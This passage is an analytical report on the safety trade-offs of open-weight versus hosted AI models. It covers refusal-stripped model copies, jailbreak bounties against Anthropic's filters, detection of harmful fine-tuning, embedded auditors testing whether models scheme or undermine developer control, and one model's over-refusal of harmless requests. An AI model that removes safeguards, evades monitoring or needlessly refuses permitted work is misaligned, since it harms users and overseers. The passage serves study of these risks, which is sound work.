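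Some of the free riders also help. The largest of those three accounts takes requests, and users have opened about 3,000 discussions there. Lin and colleagues found experienced members of criminal forums giving newcomers instructions and scripts for building their own substitutes for paid criminal chatbots. One skilled person's work can serve thousands of people who could not have done it themselves.

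Much of this help comes from people with no interest in harm, since anyone who makes open-weight models easier to run also makes the altered ones easier to run. Another of the three accounts had converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds for use on home computers, and only a small share of them were altered.

The obstacles that delayed safety repairs to GLM-5.2 and other models hardly affect this kind of sharing. People who want harmful answers see a model's refusals as a defect to fix. An outsider can remove the refusals without the training data or the developer's permission, and can tell at once whether the change worked. Nobody has to persuade users to install the modified copy, because they went looking for it. Safeguards that survive fine-tuning would make removing refusals slower and more expensive.

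But a misuser who already has a capable model that answers nearly everything gains little from a thousand more. 10a Labs looked for public software projects built on altered models and found that the number of new projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise sped up in mid-2025, at about the time the models became easier to install and months before the automated program multiplied their supply. Ease of installation seems to have mattered more than the number of models available.

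### What users want from local models

Many people run these models for ordinary reasons. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) is a study of r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run AI models on their own computers. The researchers used software to sort more than 52,000 posts by topic, then closely read 134 posts and 2,270 comments from March 2023 to January 2025.

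The forum's members wanted models that would not change without warning, since updates to hosted models had broken some people's work. They also wanted privacy, and one member who used a model in therapy had to keep patients' information on a local machine. Others liked being able to experiment without keeping track of charges. One calculated that a large job that cost $20 in electricity at home would have cost $400 through the cheapest hosted service.

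None of those reasons requires a model without refusals. But some members did want fewer filters so they could write horror stories and erotic role-play between adults, and they resented companies deciding what they could write. One compared a heavily filtered model to "a dull knife that can't cut". Others have professional reasons. Hugging Face's investigators needed a model that would read an attacker's commands, and WYSU quotes researchers who say altered models can help police simulate terrorist attacks or help security companies catch criminals.

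Members of r/LocalLLaMA were not very worried about misuse, arguing that bad actors would exist with or without the models. That is true, but an altered model might still make bad actors more numerous or more capable. The study also provides little evidence about how common misuse is, because people planning a crime have good reason not to discuss it on a public forum.

The argument from ordinary use is strongest for general text models, where a novelist and a fraudster can use the same modified copy. It is much weaker for image models made to depict a real person without consent, and it fails for models made to depict child abuse.

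### Downloads and harm

Download counts do not directly measure harm. Sokhansanj points out that Hugging Face does not publish how many separate people download a model, and that someone who rents a new cloud computer each day may download the same model every time. Some people also collect models and never use them. But one downloaded copy of a "celebrity" version can produce any number of pictures, and the site records nothing after the download.

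For text models, the closest thing to a count of harmful use comes from 10a Labs, which found 1,643 public software projects that used or recommended altered models. GPT-5 sorted the models in that study, and a quarter of the projects fell into a category for openly malicious purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The rest could have had good or bad uses. Even the malicious quarter isn't a count of crimes, because a project advertised as a malware generator may not work or may have no users.

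The rest of the evidence about text models is anecdotal. WYSU reports that someone in a chat room for supporters of Islamic State claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack with explosives. Nobody seems to know whether the claim was true, or whether the person learned anything a search engine would not have provided. The unaltered models in Sokhansanj's tests complied with about a fifth of unsafe requests, so the added risk from an altered copy is smaller than its 80% compliance suggests.

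Özcan and colleagues warn against taking comfort from the lack of a catastrophe so far, because the models are improving and nobody can withdraw them if a catastrophe occurs. This is a fair reason for caution about future releases, but the current evidence of harm is stronger for image models than for text models. Text models that never refuse are widespread, but there is little proof so far of how much harm they do. The IWF has counted thousands of illegal pictures made with image models, and it says the people who make them prefer open tools.

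### Removing models from public sites

Websites can take altered models down, and this probably helps more than the inability to recall downloaded copies suggests. On May 27, 2025, less than three weeks after publishing their results, Hawkins and colleagues added a note to their press release, *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025), to report that Civitai had announced it would remove every model made to depict an identifiable person, including all those in the study. An outside audit had again led to a correction at the source, but as with LAION-5B, the copies people had already downloaded remained.

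A site's rules seem to matter. At the time of the Oxford study, Hugging Face banned content that depicted people without their consent, while Civitai's rules were looser. Only 11 of the 3,872 Stable Diffusion versions examined on Hugging Face depicted identifiable people, compared with 799 of 7,119 on Civitai. The relative gap was smaller for Flux, at 14.5% on Hugging Face and 35% on Civitai. The two sites also attract different users, which could explain some of the difference. But Civitai enforced a ban on realistic depictions of children, and the researchers found no models there that broke it. The 202 models that the IWF found were on the dark web, where fewer people will come across them.

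10a Labs is more pessimistic about text models. Hugging Face no longer hosts one of the three accounts that made most of the compressed copies, but 10a Labs says copies of that account's 936 models persist elsewhere. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models they identified had also spread to at least one of five other platforms, and removing an original does little once that has happened.

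But the company's own figures suggest that a few accounts and download services would be a better target. If three accounts make half of the easily usable copies, and new software uses whichever models are most convenient, then acting against them could make altered models noticeably harder for unskilled people to obtain, though a determined criminal would still find one. Members of r/LocalLLaMA predicted that people would turn to untrustworthy sources and download something worse. The developer of the program that automates the alterations told NPR that he is already working to keep it available in case the large sites start removing such models.

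## Testing without full release: hosted models and staged access

A developer that doesn't release its weights has no downloaded copies to track down. If outsiders can test a hosted model almost as well as a downloaded one, the public could get most of the benefits of wider testing without the thousands of altered versions. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic tried several ways of giving outsiders access, and the start-up Thinking Machines proposed opening its models in stages.

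### One repair for every user

When someone tries a new jailbreak on a hosted model, the request goes through the developer's computers. An automatic filter may catch it, or staff may find it later in the records. The developer then adds examples of the jailbreak to the filter's training data, retrains the filter and installs it on the company's servers. The updated filter checks every customer's requests, including those of the person who invented the jailbreak. Customers don't have to download the update and can't refuse it.

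A hosted model fits Weber's account of debugging better than an open-weight model does. The developer pays a core group to make the repairs, and other users help by using the model. Even people who mean harm contribute, because each attempt can show the developer something else to block. Attacks on a downloaded model happen in private, so the developer learns nothing from them unless the attacker publishes the method.

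But the developer can correct only the misuse it recognises. Some companies let customers fine-tune hosted models, and a customer can remove a model's refusals by training it on examples that look harmless. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning with auditing agents*, built an AI agent that inspects the examples and questions the fine-tuned model before anyone can use it. When they set the agent to flag no more than 1% of harmless fine-tuning jobs, it caught about 56% of the harmful ones. That is far from reliable, but a provider that misses a harmful job can still shut the model down later.

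Central control also spreads a developer's mistakes to everyone. The FORTRESS test pairs dangerous requests with harmless ones that resemble them, and a good model handles both correctly. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives FORTRESS scores for the company's open-weight model, Inkling, and several others.

| Model | Hosted only? | Dangerous requests | Harmless lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|
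| Claude Fable 5 | Yes | 96.0% | 55.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 82.4% | 98.1% |
| Inkling | No | 78.0% | 95.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | No | 71.3% | 90.0% |

Fable's low score on harmless requests fits Hugging Face's trouble with blocked logs in July. GPT-5.6 Sol did well on both halves, so a developer can host a model without being so strict. But when a developer is too strict, its customers can't fix the problem themselves.

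A hosted model's misuse records also omit offenders who avoid hosted tools because they fear being identified. Someone Claude refuses can also download GLM-5.3 instead. The feedback loop can therefore make a hosted model much safer while reducing total harm by less.

### Paying people to attack a filter

A bounty can help a developer find attacks before criminals do. In 2024, Anthropic invited people to attack an experimental filter on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. The 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded.

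The filter also blocked too many harmless requests, so Anthropic rebuilt it. In February 2025 the company put the new version online for a week and let anyone try to get past it. This time 339 people took part, and four completed all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal jailbreak.

The larger group found what the smaller one had missed, but the filter had changed between the two tests, so the extra people may not be the reason. Both tests worked without anyone downloading Claude, and Anthropic could act on the results by changing its own servers, an option the judges of the OLMo contest did not have.

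### Six desks at Anthropic and four assessors at OpenAI

Bounty hunters have only a customer's access to a model, so they can miss some faults that show up in training records, a company's internal tests, or models that only its staff use. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but those testers mostly applied their own methods to a model the company gave them.

Anthropic went further, announcing on October 15, 2026, that it had begun to give "employee-like access" to six people from METR, the nonprofit that had reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The six evaluators have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk team, and the company encourages its staff to talk to them. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks.

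Anthropic has given up the right to veto what this team publishes. It can demand redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but gives them less access and weaker rights to publish.

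OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access on September 12. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. OpenAI can ask them to delay publication and remove confidential information.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether its models try to undermine their developers' control. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought Goodfire's role sounded a lot like contract work.

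Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in the most detail. Transluce staff will have six weeks, starting in early December, to judge how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour. They can read the models' raw reasoning, which the public can't see. They take no payment. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on every request for more access, though Transluce can report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

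Transluce may not publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, so someone outside management will know what the public version omits. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like".

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for some time before its staff began working inside the company. In May 2026, it examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). The case relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic staff used the model. METR thought the survey was too small and badly framed, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It agreed with the conclusion only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

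Prompting Claude would not have revealed that miscount, however many people tried. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report after the review. The change is small, but people rely on that report when they decide whether to trust the model.

Anthropic's August report argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR using only the internal version of the report, before the embedded access began. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

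The three reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version also contained examples, left out of the public one, that made the company's monitoring look weaker, so a careful outsider who read only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but let the criticism through without redactions.

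In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, after seeing a great deal of private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but adds that those models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself.

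Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its stated reason, quoted in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions about risk and list what it had to leave out.

That reason is sensible, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could make AI more dangerous elsewhere. But METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when a second opinion is most useful. When Rosati and colleagues doubted the explanation in *Deep Ignorance*, they could download the models and test it, but nobody can do that with METR's assessment. The redactions also make it harder for developers who can't see the evidence to learn from it.

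A few people with good access found problems that large contests could not have found. Everyone else has to rely on these testers' judgement, and on the company's judgement of what the testers may reveal.

### Who chooses the auditors

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks this reliance is a mistake. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and lacks real independence, and that Anthropic could take back any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would probably have to give up the audit.

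In all three reviews, METR criticised Anthropic's evidence and then agreed that the risk was low. An honest auditor would have done that if the risk was low, but an auditor friendly to Anthropic might have done the same, so the reviews don't show which kind METR is. A better test will come when METR thinks a risk is high and Anthropic wants to continue.

The comparison with banking also works only in part, because AI companies, unlike banks, can choose their examiners and dismiss them. Within three weeks of its announcement, OpenAI's programme showed how much this matters. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment to be "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During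 AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes outside researchers who feared that the limits would prevent Apollo from reaching a firm conclusion.

The dispute is only days old, and Apollo may still get more access. The disagreement became public because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work. That right can't replace access, but it stops a company from presenting a narrow inspection as a thorough one.

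Access is much easier for auditors of open-weight models. CAISI didn't need permission to test GLM-5.2, and other groups could check its results on the same weights. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's arrangement that repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise matter alongside access.

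Outsiders can repeat some tests on hosted models too, but only while the same version is available. A developer could fix this by keeping old versions available to researchers for a few years.

Governments could address the rest of the problem by choosing the auditors and making access compulsory. For now the arrangements are largely voluntary. Anthropic and other companies have pledged to work with independent evaluators under an agreement with the White House. OpenAI says its present programme meets that pledge, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of what Altman had promised.

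A company can cheaply open a bounty to a thousand more people, as long as someone reads the reports, but it can't give that many people access to its secrets. Hosted models can therefore have many people testing them superficially and a few testing them in depth, but they offer little to university researchers who want to examine a capable model's internals without asking permission.

### Thinking Machines and the release of Inkling

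On July 31, 2026, Thinking Machines, the company run by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, suggested opening models in stages in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. A developer can first let people use a model through an interface it monitors, then let them fine-tune the model on the developer's computers, and give vetted defenders more access. It publishes the weights last, if at all. At each stage, Thinking Machines wants to "choose the most open option the evidence supports".

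Özcan and colleagues had already called for tiers of release that depend on demonstrated safety. Thinking Machines could apply the idea to Inkling, a large model that accepts text, images and sound. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI studied how the model treats vulnerable users, such as people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to get the model to show dangerous skills in hacking and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Apollo tested for scheming and sabotage.

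Thinking Machines also fine-tuned Inkling to bring out its most harmful capabilities, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, and published the weights on July 15.

Other evidence supports that conclusion, at least for hacking. Thinking Machines reports that Inkling scored 63.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, while GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download, scored 82.7%. The company knew that such comparisons were not enough, and also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle sound and images would make harmful skills easier to use.

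Outsiders can check only part of this reasoning. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) found the model card much shorter than he expects from American labs. The card does state that Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests phrased indirectly or as role-play, and it recommends that companies add their own filters.

Inkling is also a weak test of the policy, because Thinking Machines published the policy two weeks after it released the weights. The smaller Inkling-Small came closer to a staged release. The company previewed it on July 15, finished testing, and released the weights on July 30, a delay about as long as Z.ai's for GLM-5.3. The policy will matter more for the stronger successors that the company is already training, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

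### Evidence for the next stage

Saying that the evidence supports wider access means little unless the developer has decided beforehand what evidence it would accept. The right standard also changes from one stage to the next.

Opening a monitored interface to the public is the easiest decision to reverse. A developer could open one once a well-paid bounty has failed to produce a universal jailbreak for the most dangerous subjects and the developer has shown that it can detect a new attack and change its filter quickly. It should also know that the filter doesn't turn away too many honest users, because otherwise security teams will move to models without one.

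Hosted fine-tuning needs a way to catch harmful jobs. Egler and colleagues' agent would miss more than two in five of them, which may be tolerable for a weak model but not for one that could help with a biological weapon. Hosted fine-tuning is also useful for research. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* suggests using fine-tuning access to measure whether filtering training data reduces dangerous abilities, and what a model can still learn from the data that passes the filter.

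A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights should assume that someone will remove the refusals and filters. The decision should therefore rest mainly on tests of what the model can do after it has been fine-tuned for harm, with search tools and about as much computing power as a serious attacker could afford. Outsiders should run these tests, because the inventors of earlier safeguards often overestimated how well they would hold up.

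If a new model can find many of the software flaws that Anthropic has reported but maintainers have not yet fixed, that is a reason to withhold its weights. The case for release would be stronger once maintainers had fixed most of the serious flaws and users had installed the fixes.

A few months without incident on a monitored interface would be much weaker evidence, because criminals who worry about being caught may wait until they can download the model. Those months can show that ordinary users don't stumble into harm and that the developer responds well to reports, but they can't show what people will do with the model when their use isn't monitored.

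Delaying release also keeps the weights from defenders and researchers, and another developer may soon release an equally capable model. Thinking Machines accepts that the stages have to move quickly enough for what defenders learn to stay useful.

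## A worked model of how safety value changes with numbers

Each stage of a staged release gives more people access to a model. Whether that makes the model safer depends on how quickly the benefits and harms grow, and a small calculation can show how they interact. All the values are assumptions chosen for illustration, so the pattern of the results matters more than the numbers.

### How many flaws the auditors find

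Suppose that an AI model has F flaws and that n auditors examine it independently. Each has the same probability, q, of finding any given flaw. One auditor misses the flaw with probability 1 − q, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − q)^n. That gives

expected finds = F[1 − (1 − q)^n]

If there are 100 flaws and q = 0.01, an auditor working alone finds one flaw on average. Ten auditors together find 9.6, 100 find 63.4, and 1,000 find nearly all of them. The first ten auditors add almost one flaw each, while the last 900 add about 0.04 each, because most of what they find is already known.

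### What each find is worth

Count the harm prevented by repairing a flaw in every copy as 1. Let u be the share of copies that receive the repair, and g the carry-over to later or other models. Let k be the harm that attackers would do with the finding if nobody repaired any copies. Then

net value per find = u + g − k(1 − u)

If k is 0.3 and 45% of copies of ordinary software receive the repair, with no carry-over, each find is worth 0.45 − 0.3 × 0.55, or +0.285. The developer of an open-weight model can't update downloaded copies. If only 5% of copies receive the repair, each find is worth 0.05 − 0.3 × 0.95, or −0.235, so publishing the find does more harm than good.

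Carry-over can reverse this. If g is 0.5, the lesson from each find prevents half as much harm elsewhere as a complete repair would have prevented in this model, and each find is worth +0.265.

| Auditors | Expected finds | Software, g = 0 | Open weights, g = 0 | Open weights, g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | +2.7 | −2.2 | +2.5 |
| 100 | 63.4 | +18.1 | −14.9 | +16.8 |
| 1,000 | 100.0 | +28.5 | −23.5 | +26.5 |

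Going from 10 auditors to 1,000 makes every total about ten times larger but doesn't change its sign, which depends on u, g and k. With k at 0.3 and no carry-over, a find breaks even when 23% of copies receive the repair. If g is larger than k, a find has a net benefit even if nobody repairs anything.

Real software falls on both sides of that 23%. The response to Heartbleed would justify a u above 0.9, but most of the flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source maintainers in 2026 still had no patch in November. Those reports were less dangerous than the formula suggests, because attackers can't read private reports. Reporting privately lowers k and may do more good than recruiting another auditor.

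### Subtracting misuse

The totals so far leave out people who use the model to do harm. Assume that misuse costs 0.01 for each person with access, and that everyone with access is also an auditor. For an open-weight model with a carry-over of 0.5, the results are:

| People with access | Value of finds | Misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.1 | +2.4 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 1 | +15.8 |
| 1,000 | 26.5 | 10 | +16.5 |
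| 10,000 | 26.5 | 100 | −73.5 |

The total peaks at about +22.2 with 327 people and falls to zero at about 2,650. Discovery levels off because the auditors run out of flaws to find, but misuse keeps rising with each new user.

Treating every user as an auditor favors open weights, because a popular model can have millions of downloads and only a handful of serious auditors. If the two groups are counted separately, auditors can add at most 26.5 units of value, and 2,650 users are enough to cancel that. The real loss per user could be far below 0.01 units, but nobody seems to have measured it.

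Misuse may not rise in a straight line either. It could grow faster than the number of users, because one altered copy can serve many unskilled people. But the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* predicts that misuse of the largest models will come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and modifying them takes expensive hardware and expertise. If those groups are few and download early, misuse could level off. If it leveled off at 20, the total for 10,000 people would be +6.5 instead of −73.5.

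### When openness helps both sides equally

Access to a system's inner workings helps attackers search for flaws too. Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, worked out what this means for source code in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002). He began with the result that, after t hours of testing and repair, the remaining bugs in a large program cause failures at a rate of roughly K/t, where K depends on the quality of the original code. A program therefore needs about 10,000 hours of testing to run for 10,000 hours between failures.

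Now suppose the owner hides the source code, so that every bug takes seven times as long to find. Testers remove fewer bugs in the same time, but attackers also need seven times as long to find any that remain. The two effects cancel, and the failure rate after t hours is still K/t. Anderson concluded that, in an ideal world, openness helps attack and defence equally.

The argument holds only if a bug disappears once a tester finds it. A hosted model comes fairly close to meeting this condition, because its developer can fix the only version anyone uses. Releasing the weights may make searching easier for both auditors and attackers, but under the assumed values, 95% of copies stay unchanged after an auditor finds a bug. The benefits to the two sides then no longer cancel out, and attackers gain more.

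Slow repair was one of the other reasons Anderson expected the balance to fail in practice. IBM typically fixed bugs in its mainframe software only the eighth time someone reported them. Anderson's team once gave a vendor nine months to fix a flaw, and the vendor spent all of it arguing about which department was to blame.

Rare bugs also favour attackers. Anderson imagined a system with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker needs to find only one, and finding any one of them takes about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, so the chance that the defender has removed the attacker's bug is about 0.1%.

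Prompts that defeat an AI model's safeguards may be more like those million bugs than like the 100 flaws assumed here. The successful attacks in Gray Swan's late-2025 contest showed no sign of running out. Many were rewordings of one trick, so a good repair might stop thousands of them. But if there are also very many distinct weaknesses, no crowd of auditors will find most of them.

### Flaws and auditors that are not alike

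A single value of q also makes the search look easier than it is. Suppose half of the 100 flaws are fairly easy to find, with q = 0.0199, and half are very hard, with q = 0.0001. The average is still 0.01.

| Auditors | Finds, equal flaws | Finds, easy and hard flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 43.8 |
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 54.8 |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 81.6 |

A thousand auditors now miss 45 flaws. If the other values stay the same, the total after misuse peaks with about 170 people instead of 327, at only half its earlier height. Anderson also modelled bugs that vary in how hard they are to find. In those equations, each tenfold increase in testing uncovers about the same number of further bugs.

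Auditors also differ in skill. Ten experts who each have a 10% chance of finding a given flaw would find 65.1 of the original 100, slightly more than the 63.4 found by 100 ordinary auditors. Using the same tools lowers the total because auditors find more of the same flaws. If 1,000 auditors work in groups of 20 and everyone in a group finds exactly the same flaws, they find only 39.5, as many as 50 independent auditors would. The bug-bounty results discussed earlier suggest that real crowds have avoided much of this loss, but those results date from before most researchers used the same few AI models.

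Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, measured how often people reported the same flaw in two web browsers, Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Depending on the browser and the type of release, a second person independently reported between 4% and 12% of the flaws. If all flaws were equally hard to find and all reporters equally able, so little duplication would mean that they had found less than a quarter of the flaws. In the calculation with 100 auditors, 42% of the flaws they found were each found by at least two of them.

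The browser figures probably understate the overlap, since a patch stops anyone from finding the same flaw again. The average time to a patch ranged from 12 days for Chromium's development versions to 103 days for Firefox's.

Atefi and colleagues also found that outside bug hunters, the browsers' own security teams, and attackers tended to find different types of flaws. This is a good reason to invite outsiders, but they may spend much of their time on flaws that no attacker would have used.

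### Both sides search harder

So far only the number of auditors has changed. Better tools can help attackers at the same time, which is the case that Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, examined. In their simplest version, attackers and defenders search the same system at random. Any flaw that the defenders find becomes useless to attackers. If the system has N flaws, the attackers find A and the defenders find D, the attackers can expect to have

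A × (N − D)/N

flaws that the defenders don't know about. With 100 flaws, if each side finds 10, the attackers have 9 usable ones. If each finds 50, they have 25, and if each finds all 100, they have none. More searching at first helps attackers, who find flaws the defenders missed, and later helps defenders, who eventually find nearly everything.

The shift towards defence depends on what Garfinkel and Dafoe call local defence superiority, which here means that defenders can close the flaws they find. Open weights break this condition because a repair may not reach every copy. If it reaches only a share u of copies, D in the formula becomes uD, and the formula then gives the average number of flaws an attacker can use per copy.

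| Flaws found by each side | All copies repaired | 45% repaired | 5% repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.0 | 9.6 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 25.0 | 38.8 | 48.8 |
| 100 | 0 | 55.0 | 95.0 |

With this change, the number of usable flaws starts to fall only if repairs reach more than half of the copies. Below that, attackers keep gaining until both sides have found every flaw. The assumed value for ordinary software, 45%, is just below half. Patching after Heartbleed was well above it, and an open-weight model, at 5%, is far below it.

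The share u also depends on the flaw. Even in an open-weight model, u might be high for a flaw that lets a web page hijack a company's agent, because the company wants the flaw fixed.

Garfinkel and Dafoe add that defenders gain when both sides tend to find the same flaws. AI tools reduce the variety of flaws that auditors find, but if attackers use the same tools, auditors may be more likely to find the flaws that attackers would have used. This helps only if someone repairs the flaws.

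### Flaws that attackers would have found anyway

The formula for the value of a find credits each repair as if attackers would certainly have discovered the flaw. It also charges each disclosure as if they never would have. To correct both, let a be the chance that attackers would have found the flaw by themselves:

net value per find = au + g − k(1 − a)(1 − u)

Without carry-over, a find is now worth having if *a* is above about 27% for the assumed ordinary software, or above about 85% for the open-weight model.

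The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers are unlikely to rediscover a flaw that defenders have found, which would make much of the defenders' searching pointless. The browser data give some support to the claim that rediscovery is unlikely, since only 4% to 12% of flaws had a second reporter. But searching can still be worthwhile if nearly every copy gets the repair. With u at 0.95, a chance of rediscovery of less than 2% is enough to make a find worthwhile. Rescorla's argument is therefore stronger for open-weight models, whose copies rarely receive repairs, than for software that updates itself.

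Shevlane and Dafoe add that publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who have enough skill to apply the knowledge but not to produce it. More capable attackers can manage without the publication, and less capable ones can't use it. Publishing weights widens this zone, because people who could never afford to train a model can still run one. Publishing findings with a ready-made attack widens it further.

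They also warn against judging by the most sophisticated attackers. Keeping a developer's findings secret might not hinder a government's hackers at all, but it might greatly hinder a small criminal group. In the formula, *a* would be close to 1 for the government and close to 0 for the group, and an average could hide the difference.

Some harms are hard to repair even if every copy of the model is under control. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a company's chief executive by phone. They succeeded because people trust familiar voices, and no software update can change that habit quickly. Programs that detect artificial speech might help, but they could require monitoring private calls and sometimes flag real voices. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore thought that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. So u can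 be low in the calculation for reasons that have nothing to do with open weights.

### When repairs can't keep up

Keeping u constant also means that maintainers repair the thousandth flaw as readily as the first. Suppose instead that the maintainers of ordinary software can deal with only 20 finds and that attackers learn of the rest. Each of the first 20 adds 0.285 to the total and each further find subtracts 0.3. More auditors then do change the sign of the total, which is +2.7 with ten auditors, −7.3 with 100 and −18.3 with 1,000.

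This example overstates the harm if the extra findings are trivial or stay private, as many of Anthropic's have. But it shows how a discovery effort that helps at a small scale can become harmful at a large one, even if no auditor's work gets worse.

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, simulated this problem in networks of 260 connected systems, where new flaws kept appearing and each system could repair only so many at a time. Faster discovery led to larger backlogs and more compromised systems. In one test, AI found flaws eight times as fast in a network with a few heavily connected hubs. Doubling repair capacity left a risk score of 0.66, while weakening the connections between systems by 60% left 0.83. In the abstract, Faghani favours weakening the connections in such networks, but in this test doubling repair capacity led to lower risk. Doing both gave the lowest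 score, 0.62.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) gives a numerical example with a different bottleneck. In it, AI speeds up patching so much that discovery becomes the slowest step and the expected number of attacks grows without bound, so extra auditors would help. The two results are compatible because they assume different speeds. For open-source software in 2026, the backlogs at curl and among Anthropic's findings look more like Faghani's case. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) also places the bottleneck at validating, patching and shipping fixes, rather than at finding more bugs.

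Hiring more people to repair open-weight models would solve only part of the problem, because a corrected version still has to reach the copies in use.

### Misuse that would have happened anyway

The misuse figure of 0.01 per person counts all the harm people do with the model, including harm they could have done without it. Marginal risk counts only the harm the model adds. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed six steps for assessing marginal risk. An assessor names the threat, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily people could defend against it, and states what remains uncertain.

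Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. In their own assessments, they judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had tools for that and defenders could use AI too. They judged that open models added considerable risk of sexual images made without consent, because people could fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person.

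The image assessment has held up well against later counts on Civitai, but the assessment of software flaws is out of date. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated searches for software flaws with open models, and they assumed that better AI would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. GLM-5.3 has since written working browser exploits, so this assessment needs redoing with current models.

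Suppose 90% of the misuse would have happened anyway. The added harm per person then falls from 0.01 to 0.001, and the net safety value for 10,000 people rises from −73.5 to +16.5. The net value now peaks at about 556 people and reaches zero at 26,500 instead of 2,650. A low marginal risk therefore makes a much larger number of users acceptable, although the harm would eventually outweigh the benefit of audits if misuse kept growing with the number of users.

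The result depends heavily on what an assessor treats as already available. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with existing open and closed models, including DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that the company relied on this comparison more than in earlier releases because it could do little after publishing the weights. An assessor could instead compare a release with the technology of 2023. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which kind of comparison they use.

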